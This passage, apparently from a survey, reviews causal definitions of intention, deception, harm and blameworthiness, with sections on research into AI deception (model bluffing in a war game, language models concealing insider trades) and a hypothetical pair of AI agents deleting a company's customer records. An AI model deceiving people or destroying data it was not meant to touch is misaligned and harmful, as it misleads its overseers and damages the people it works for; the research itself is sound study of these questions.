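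Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned the behavioural test into multiple-choice questions. For example, a model advises a user with a headache, then advises the same user again after being told that they have already taken a painkiller. If it picks one helpful answer and then switches to another, it is scored as intending to help. The largest models of the time scored nearly perfectly and the smallest scored lowest. Part of that difference probably reflects reading comprehension, since a model that overlooks the new sentence has no reason to switch. No model consistently showed an intention to use unethical means, such as spreading rumours about a boss to get the boss's job. The researchers list as a limitation that GPT-4 both wrote the questions and was one of the models tested.

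*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) instead looks for evidence of intention after the fact, by scoring an agent's actions on their "intention quotient" and agency. If the result is inconclusive, the method generates similar scenarios and combines the evidence from all of them. This could help with the assassin example, because the backup could miss in some of those scenarios.

### Deception

Ward and others used an earlier form of this definition of intention to define deception in 2023. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, summarise the result. An agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if:

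- S intentionally causes T's decision;
- T believes the proposition, and it is false;
- S does not believe the proposition.

Belief is also defined by behaviour here. T believes a proposition if T acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definition with a war game between two players, S and T. S is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T, who sees this, wants to attack only if S is weak. S gets 2 if T doesn't attack, and separately gets 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. T attacks only if S retreats. Always defending gives S an expected utility of 2.9, while the honest policy of retreating when weak gives 2.8. If T were guaranteed not to attack, honesty would be better,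 with an expected utility of 3.0. So when a weak S defends, it intentionally causes T not to attack. T acts as though S is strong, which S knows is false, so S deceives T.

A backup causes the same problem as before. Suppose that S has an ally who, if a weak S retreated, would with probability 0.4 convince T that S was strong. Honesty now gives S an expected utility of 2.88, which is still less than S gets by always defending. But S intentionally causes T's decision only in settings where the ally would have done nothing. If the ally would have stepped in, S's bluff is not deception under the definition, even though T believed it.

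This matters more for judging a particular case of deception than for preventing deception. Sahbane and colleagues' algorithm checks every setting and rejects a policy if it is deceptive in any of them. It would reject the bluff, because in some settings the ally would have done nothing. In their two small games, agents trained with this check learned the best honest policy. Another method, which removes S's influence on T during training, worked in the war game but failed in a game where S could gain only by influencing T.

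Later work differs on whose intention matters. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adopts the 2023 definition for a system of safeguards for research on deceptive algorithms, but looks for intention in the algorithm's design. An outcome counts as intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This avoids having to find an intention in the algorithm itself, but it doesn't obviously cover a system that learns to mislead people when its designers didn't want it to.

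In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) counts a system as deceptive only if the system itself intends to mislead, though a person may have supplied the goal. He imagines a program that flips one coin to decide whether to trade on insider information and another to decide whether to say that it did. A quarter of the time it trades and doesn't admit it, which looks like deceit, but it never chooses an answer for its effect on anyone. To distinguish deceit from error, Shkolnikov compares false denials of a trade, which protect the gains, with false admissions, which protect nothing. If a model favours only the false denials, that is some evidence that the benefit of misleading people affects its answers. In experiments with two families of models, he found deceptive-looking behaviour without the proposed mechanism, but also direct evidence that what the recipient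 knows can affect a model's preference for a deceptive answer.

Other researchers define deception without intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) defines it as a misrepresentation that can bring about some behaviour in the recipient, typically to the deceiver's benefit. The paper leaves out intention because it is unsettled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to language models. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes systems that "induce false beliefs to secure self-beneficial outcomes". These definitions still face the problem of backups, because inducing a belief is a way of causing it. If S bluffs, and the ally would have misled T if S hadn't, we need a definition of actual causation to conclude that S induced T's false belief.

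## Definitions of harm and responsibility, 2004–2026

People can harm others by accident, so a definition of harm has to consider an act's effects as well as the reasons for it. Researchers have used causal models to define harm, degree of responsibility and blameworthiness. Cases with a backup cause or a second sufficient cause are difficult for definitions of all three.

### Harm as being worse off

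The most widely accepted definition of harm is the *counterfactual comparative account*, under which an act harms someone if and only if that person would have been better off overall without it. The victim doesn't have to end up badly off, so someone who steals half of a lottery jackpot harms the winner, even though the winner is still rich. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts from this account.

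The account applies a but-for test to well-being, so it fails in cases of preemption. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs just before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have been no better off without Alice's theft, so the account implies that Alice did not harm him. Eve didn't harm him either, since she stole nothing. The philosopher Ben Bradley made the same objection with a story in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball would have killed him.

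Bradley also objected that the account confuses harming people with failing to benefit them. If Alice considers giving Bob some golf clubs and then keeps them, Bob is worse off than he would have been with the gift, but Alice does not seem to have harmed him. Bradley concluded in 2012 that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved concepts.

Other philosophers reply that to harm someone is to *cause* a bad state of affairs. They disagree about what makes the state bad:

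- It may be bad in itself. Elizabeth Harman's examples include pain, disease, disability and death. This handles Batman but not the lottery winner.
- It may be a state without which the person would have been better off. This handles Bob if the state is "Bob has no clubs", but not if it is "Alice has Bob's clubs", because without that state Eve would have had them.
- It may be worse than a particular alternative. Under Thomas Bontly's version, an event harms someone if that event, rather than some other event, caused one state rather than a better one.

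Beckers, Chockler and Halpern point out in *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) that none of these replies defines causation. The replies therefore don't explain why Alice caused Bob's loss when he would have lost the clubs anyway.

### A formula for harm

Richens and colleagues keep the counterfactual account and turn it into a quantity. They compare what an agent did, *a*, with a default action, *ā*, such as giving a patient no treatment. Let *x* be the circumstances, *y* the actual outcome, *y\** an outcome that the default action might have produced, and U the person's utility. With finitely many outcomes, the harm is:

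- h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max(0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)), summed over every y\*

Harm is defined here as the person's expected loss of utility compared with the default action, given what actually happened. The definition takes the larger of zero and the loss in each case, so gains in some cases don't cancel losses in others.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. The allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated.

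| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recover | 80% | 80% |
| Patients who die but would have lived untreated (harm) | 0% | 0.5 × 0.2 = 10% |
| Patients who live but would have died untreated (benefit) | 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% | 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% |

Both treatments raise the recovery rate from 50% to 80%, so benefit minus harm is 30% for each. An agent that cares only about recovery rates has no reason to prefer either treatment, but doctors prefer Treatment 1.

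Recovery rates alone are not enough to determine how many patients Treatment 2 harms. It would harm nobody if every allergic patient would have died without treatment, but 20% of patients if they would all have recovered without it. The recovery rates would be the same in both cases, so we need a causal model to tell them apart.

Richens and colleagues propose that AI systems subtract a multiple of the expected harm from the utility they maximise. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, a slightly lower dose than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% but the average benefit by only 2%. They also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent whose objective depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will choose needlessly harmful actions after some change in its environment, even if it retrains.

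The basic formula gives the wrong answer about Alice's theft, which has the same equations as the trainee assassin's shot. Eve would have stolen the clubs if Alice hadn't, so the formula gives a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues therefore also define *path-specific harm*, which counts only the effects along chosen paths in the graph. If we ignore Alice's effect on Eve, then Eve steals nothing even if Alice doesn't steal the clubs, so Bob keeps them. If the clubs are worth 1 to Bob, the direct harm is 1.

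The user has to choose the paths, because the equations don't determine them. Suppose that Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents Eve from stealing $2. Now suppose that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice shoots him to spare him the torture. Richens and colleagues give both stories the same equations, but think that Alice harmed Bob in the first and, in the most relevant sense, not in the second. They use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, and conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the modeller too much freedom.

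### A default level of utility

Beckers and colleagues use Halpern's 2015 definition of causation and a default level of utility instead of a default action. An event harms a person if:

- the actual outcome is worse for that person than the default level;
- the event, rather than some alternative to it, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The event *strictly* harms the person if, in addition, the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

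This definition handles Alice's theft without requiring us to choose paths. Halpern's definition lets us hold fixed the fact that Eve did not steal the clubs, so Bob would have kept them if Alice had not stolen them. If the default is that people keep their property, Alice harmed Bob. In the Batman case, we hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him.

The default utility distinguishes harming from failing to benefit. Bob had no reason to expect a gift, so his default is to have no new clubs, and Alice doesn't harm him by keeping hers. Beckers and colleagues make the same point about tips. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters rely on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Only the default differs between the two countries, not the equations or utilities.

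They also apply the definition to a case in which Bob's self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead. Bob would need 10 seconds to take control, but the cars will collide within 8. The self-driving car swerves into a fence and injures Bob, who would have suffered worse injuries in the collision. If we hold fixed the fact that the cars did not collide, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have been worse. But if the car could have alerted Bob and he could have steered to safety, the swerve did strictly harm him. Whether the swerve strictly harmed Bob therefore depends on which options the model includes, and he and the manufacturer can disagree about that even if they agree about what happened.

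### Comparing the two definitions

The two approaches also differ on a case of symmetric overdetermination that is not taken from either paper. Alice and Eve simultaneously send commands to erase the only copy of Bob's photographs, and either command alone would have been enough. As with the clubs, keeping the photographs is worth 1 to Bob and losing them is worth 0.

| Definition | Alice steals the clubs; Eve was ready to | Alice and Eve both erase the photographs |
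|---|---|---|
| Total harm done by Alice (Richens and colleagues) | 0 | 0 |
| Direct harm done by Alice (Richens and colleagues) | 1 | 0 |
| Beckers and colleagues, if Bob's default is to keep his property | Alice harmed Bob | The two commands together harmed Bob, but neither did alone |
| Beckers and colleagues, if Bob's default is to lose it | No harm | No harm |

Path-specific harm doesn't help with the photographs, because Eve's command doesn't depend on Alice's and there is no path to ignore. Beckers and colleagues' result comes from the 2015 definition, under which each command is only part of a cause. If they used the 2001 or 2005 definition, or Lee and Bareinboim's, each command would count as harming Bob by itself. But Lee and Bareinboim's definition would also imply that Alice's theft did not harm Bob, for the same reason that the trainee's shot isn't a cause under it.

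The default utility determines only whether Bob's loss is bad enough to count as harm. It can't identify who caused the loss, because Bob's utility is the same whoever did. Richens and colleagues use this limitation in a counterexample. A soldier is drowning while two enemy sharpshooters watch. One will shoot the soldier if an officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if the officer doesn't. The officer makes no attempt, and the second sharpshooter kills the soldier.

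If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The definition therefore implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. This is the familiar mistake about switches, since the officer's decision only determined who would shoot. If the default were set low enough that the officer did not count as harming the soldier, the sharpshooter would not count as harming the soldier either.

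The equations in the counterexample imply that the soldier would have drowned without the second sharpshooter's bullet, so neither definition counts the shot as harmful. Both definitions give the obvious answer only if the equations include another variable for whether the soldier drowned.

The definitions also disagree about the two treatments. Beckers and colleagues compare an act with every alternative in the model. If survival is the default, both treatments harm 16% of patients under their definition. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, and Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those. Treatment 2 kills 20%, and 80% of those would have survived with Treatment 1. The difference that Richens and colleagues wanted to capture disappears unless the modeller compares each treatment only with no treatment.

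Measuring harm against a default action has drawbacks too. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare and terrible reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the harm is 0. Richens and colleagues reply that someone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should use "no treatment" as the default. This default gives the right answer, but the formula doesn't determine which default to use.

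### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), propose a measure that takes account of how many others contributed to an outcome. An event that is not a cause of the outcome, by the 2001 Halpern–Pearl definition, has degree of responsibility 0. For a cause, the degree is:

- 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other variables we must change before the outcome counterfactually depends on the event

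If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five other voters must change sides before any one vote decides the result. Each voter therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins by 6 to 5, each of the six winning votes already decides the result, so each of those voters has degree 1. Their degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of a total.

Alice has degree of responsibility 1 for the loss of the golf clubs, because holding Eve at not stealing doesn't change what actually happened. When both erase the photographs, each has degree 1/2. If both commands had been necessary, each would have had degree 1. Someone whose act was enough alone is therefore less responsible than someone whose act needed help, which is hard to accept as a judgment about wrongdoing.

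In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) calls the measure "admittedly a naive definition". He suggests that responsibility might instead fall as 1/2^k, or that some variables should have more weight. In one example, one voter controls 8 votes, another controls 3, and both support the winner. If each must cast all their votes together, the smaller voter is not a cause and has degree of responsibility 0. If the voters can split their votes, the smaller voter has degree 1/2, and this would still be true if the smaller voter had one vote and the other had a thousand.

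Mistakes about causation carry over into the degree of responsibility. In the loaded-gun case, the prisoner's death depends on A's loading only if B shoots and C doesn't. That takes two changes, so A has degree 1/3 for a death that A did not cause. A switch that only selects the route by which a light comes on has degree 1.

Chockler and Halpern also define a *degree of blame*, which is the expected degree of responsibility of an agent's act, given what the agent believed before acting. Suppose ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, knowing that only one rifle has a live bullet but not which one. The marksman with the live bullet has degree of responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but if they consider each rifle equally likely to have it, all ten have degree of blame 1/10. A court might instead use the beliefs that the agent ought to have had, for example if a doctor failed to read about a drug's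 side effects.

### Blameworthiness

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define blameworthiness without using actual causation. They compare an act *a* with each alternative *a′* by how much more likely the act made the outcome, and by how costly the alternative would have been:

- δ = max(0, P(outcome if a) − P(outcome if a′))
- blameworthiness relative to a′ = δ × (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N

Here c is the cost of an act, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. The larger N is, the less costs reduce blameworthiness. The agent's blameworthiness is the highest value obtained for any alternative act. If Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, δ is 1, but the cost can bring Bob's blameworthiness close to 0.

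Since δ depends on what would probably have happened otherwise, a backup cause reduces it. If Alice was certain that Eve would otherwise steal the clubs, her blameworthiness for Bob's loss is 0. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also require causation and intention for moral responsibility, but these requirements don't raise a blameworthiness of 0.

### Two AI agents

Suppose that either of two AI agents can delete the only copy of a company's customer records, and that neither would lose anything by refraining. The table gives the agents' scores if both delete the records at the same time, and if the first deletes them while the second is ready to do so.

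| Measure | Both delete | First deletes; second stands ready |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 each | First agent 1; second agent 0 |
| First agent's blameworthiness, if it is certain that the second would delete the records | 0 | 0 |
| First agent's blameworthiness, if it thinks this 90% likely | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Shares of the group's blameworthiness, if each is certain about the other | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

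If refraining had cost the first agent 2 and N were 10, its blameworthiness in the third row would fall from 0.1 to 0.08.

The second row is the most worrying for anyone who runs several AI agents together, because each agent escapes blame by correctly predicting that the other will misbehave. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner noticed the same problem with fishermen who each expect the others to overfish. To address it, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, first consider what a group could have achieved by coordinating, and at what cost. They then divide the group's blameworthiness among its members using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each member adds to every possible group.

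Neither AI agent could have saved the records alone, so each has blameworthiness 0 as a group of one. Together they could have saved them at no cost, so the pair has blameworthiness 1. Each agent adds 0 when considered first and 1 when considered second, so its share of the blame is the average, 1/2. Each share would be 1/4 if coordinating had cost half of N, and 0 if the agents had no way to coordinate.

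This result makes sense when both agents delete the records. But the measure also assigns half the blame to an agent that only stood ready to delete them, because it depends on what the agents could have prevented, not on which of them caused the loss. Combining the measure with a definition of actual causation would excuse the idle agent, provided the definition handles preemption correctly.

In *Knowledge and Blameworthiness*, Naumov (2018) proposes a stricter test, under which an agent or group is blamable for an outcome only if it knew how to prevent that outcome. Under this test, neither AI agent is blamable alone in either scenario, but the pair is blamable if it knew of a joint plan that would have saved the records.

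Recent research could help with the causal part of such judgments. If both agents delete the records at once, Woydt and colleagues' 2026 algorithm would return the two deletions as a single joint cause. Someone would still have to decide how to divide the responsibility between the agents.

Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, instead define causes in terms of a history of actions, which more closely resembles an AI agent's log. They mention harm and blameworthiness as reasons to study actual causation. Earlier definitions also took account of preemption, but Liu and Belle aimed for a simpler one. Roughly, the cause is the shortest opening part of the history that brings about the outcome and without which the remaining actions would not have brought it about. If removing that part makes a later action impossible, they remove that action too. Suppose the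 first agent deletes the records and the second then sends the same command, which has no effect. Without the first command, the second would have deleted the records, so the definition counts the two commands together as the cause.
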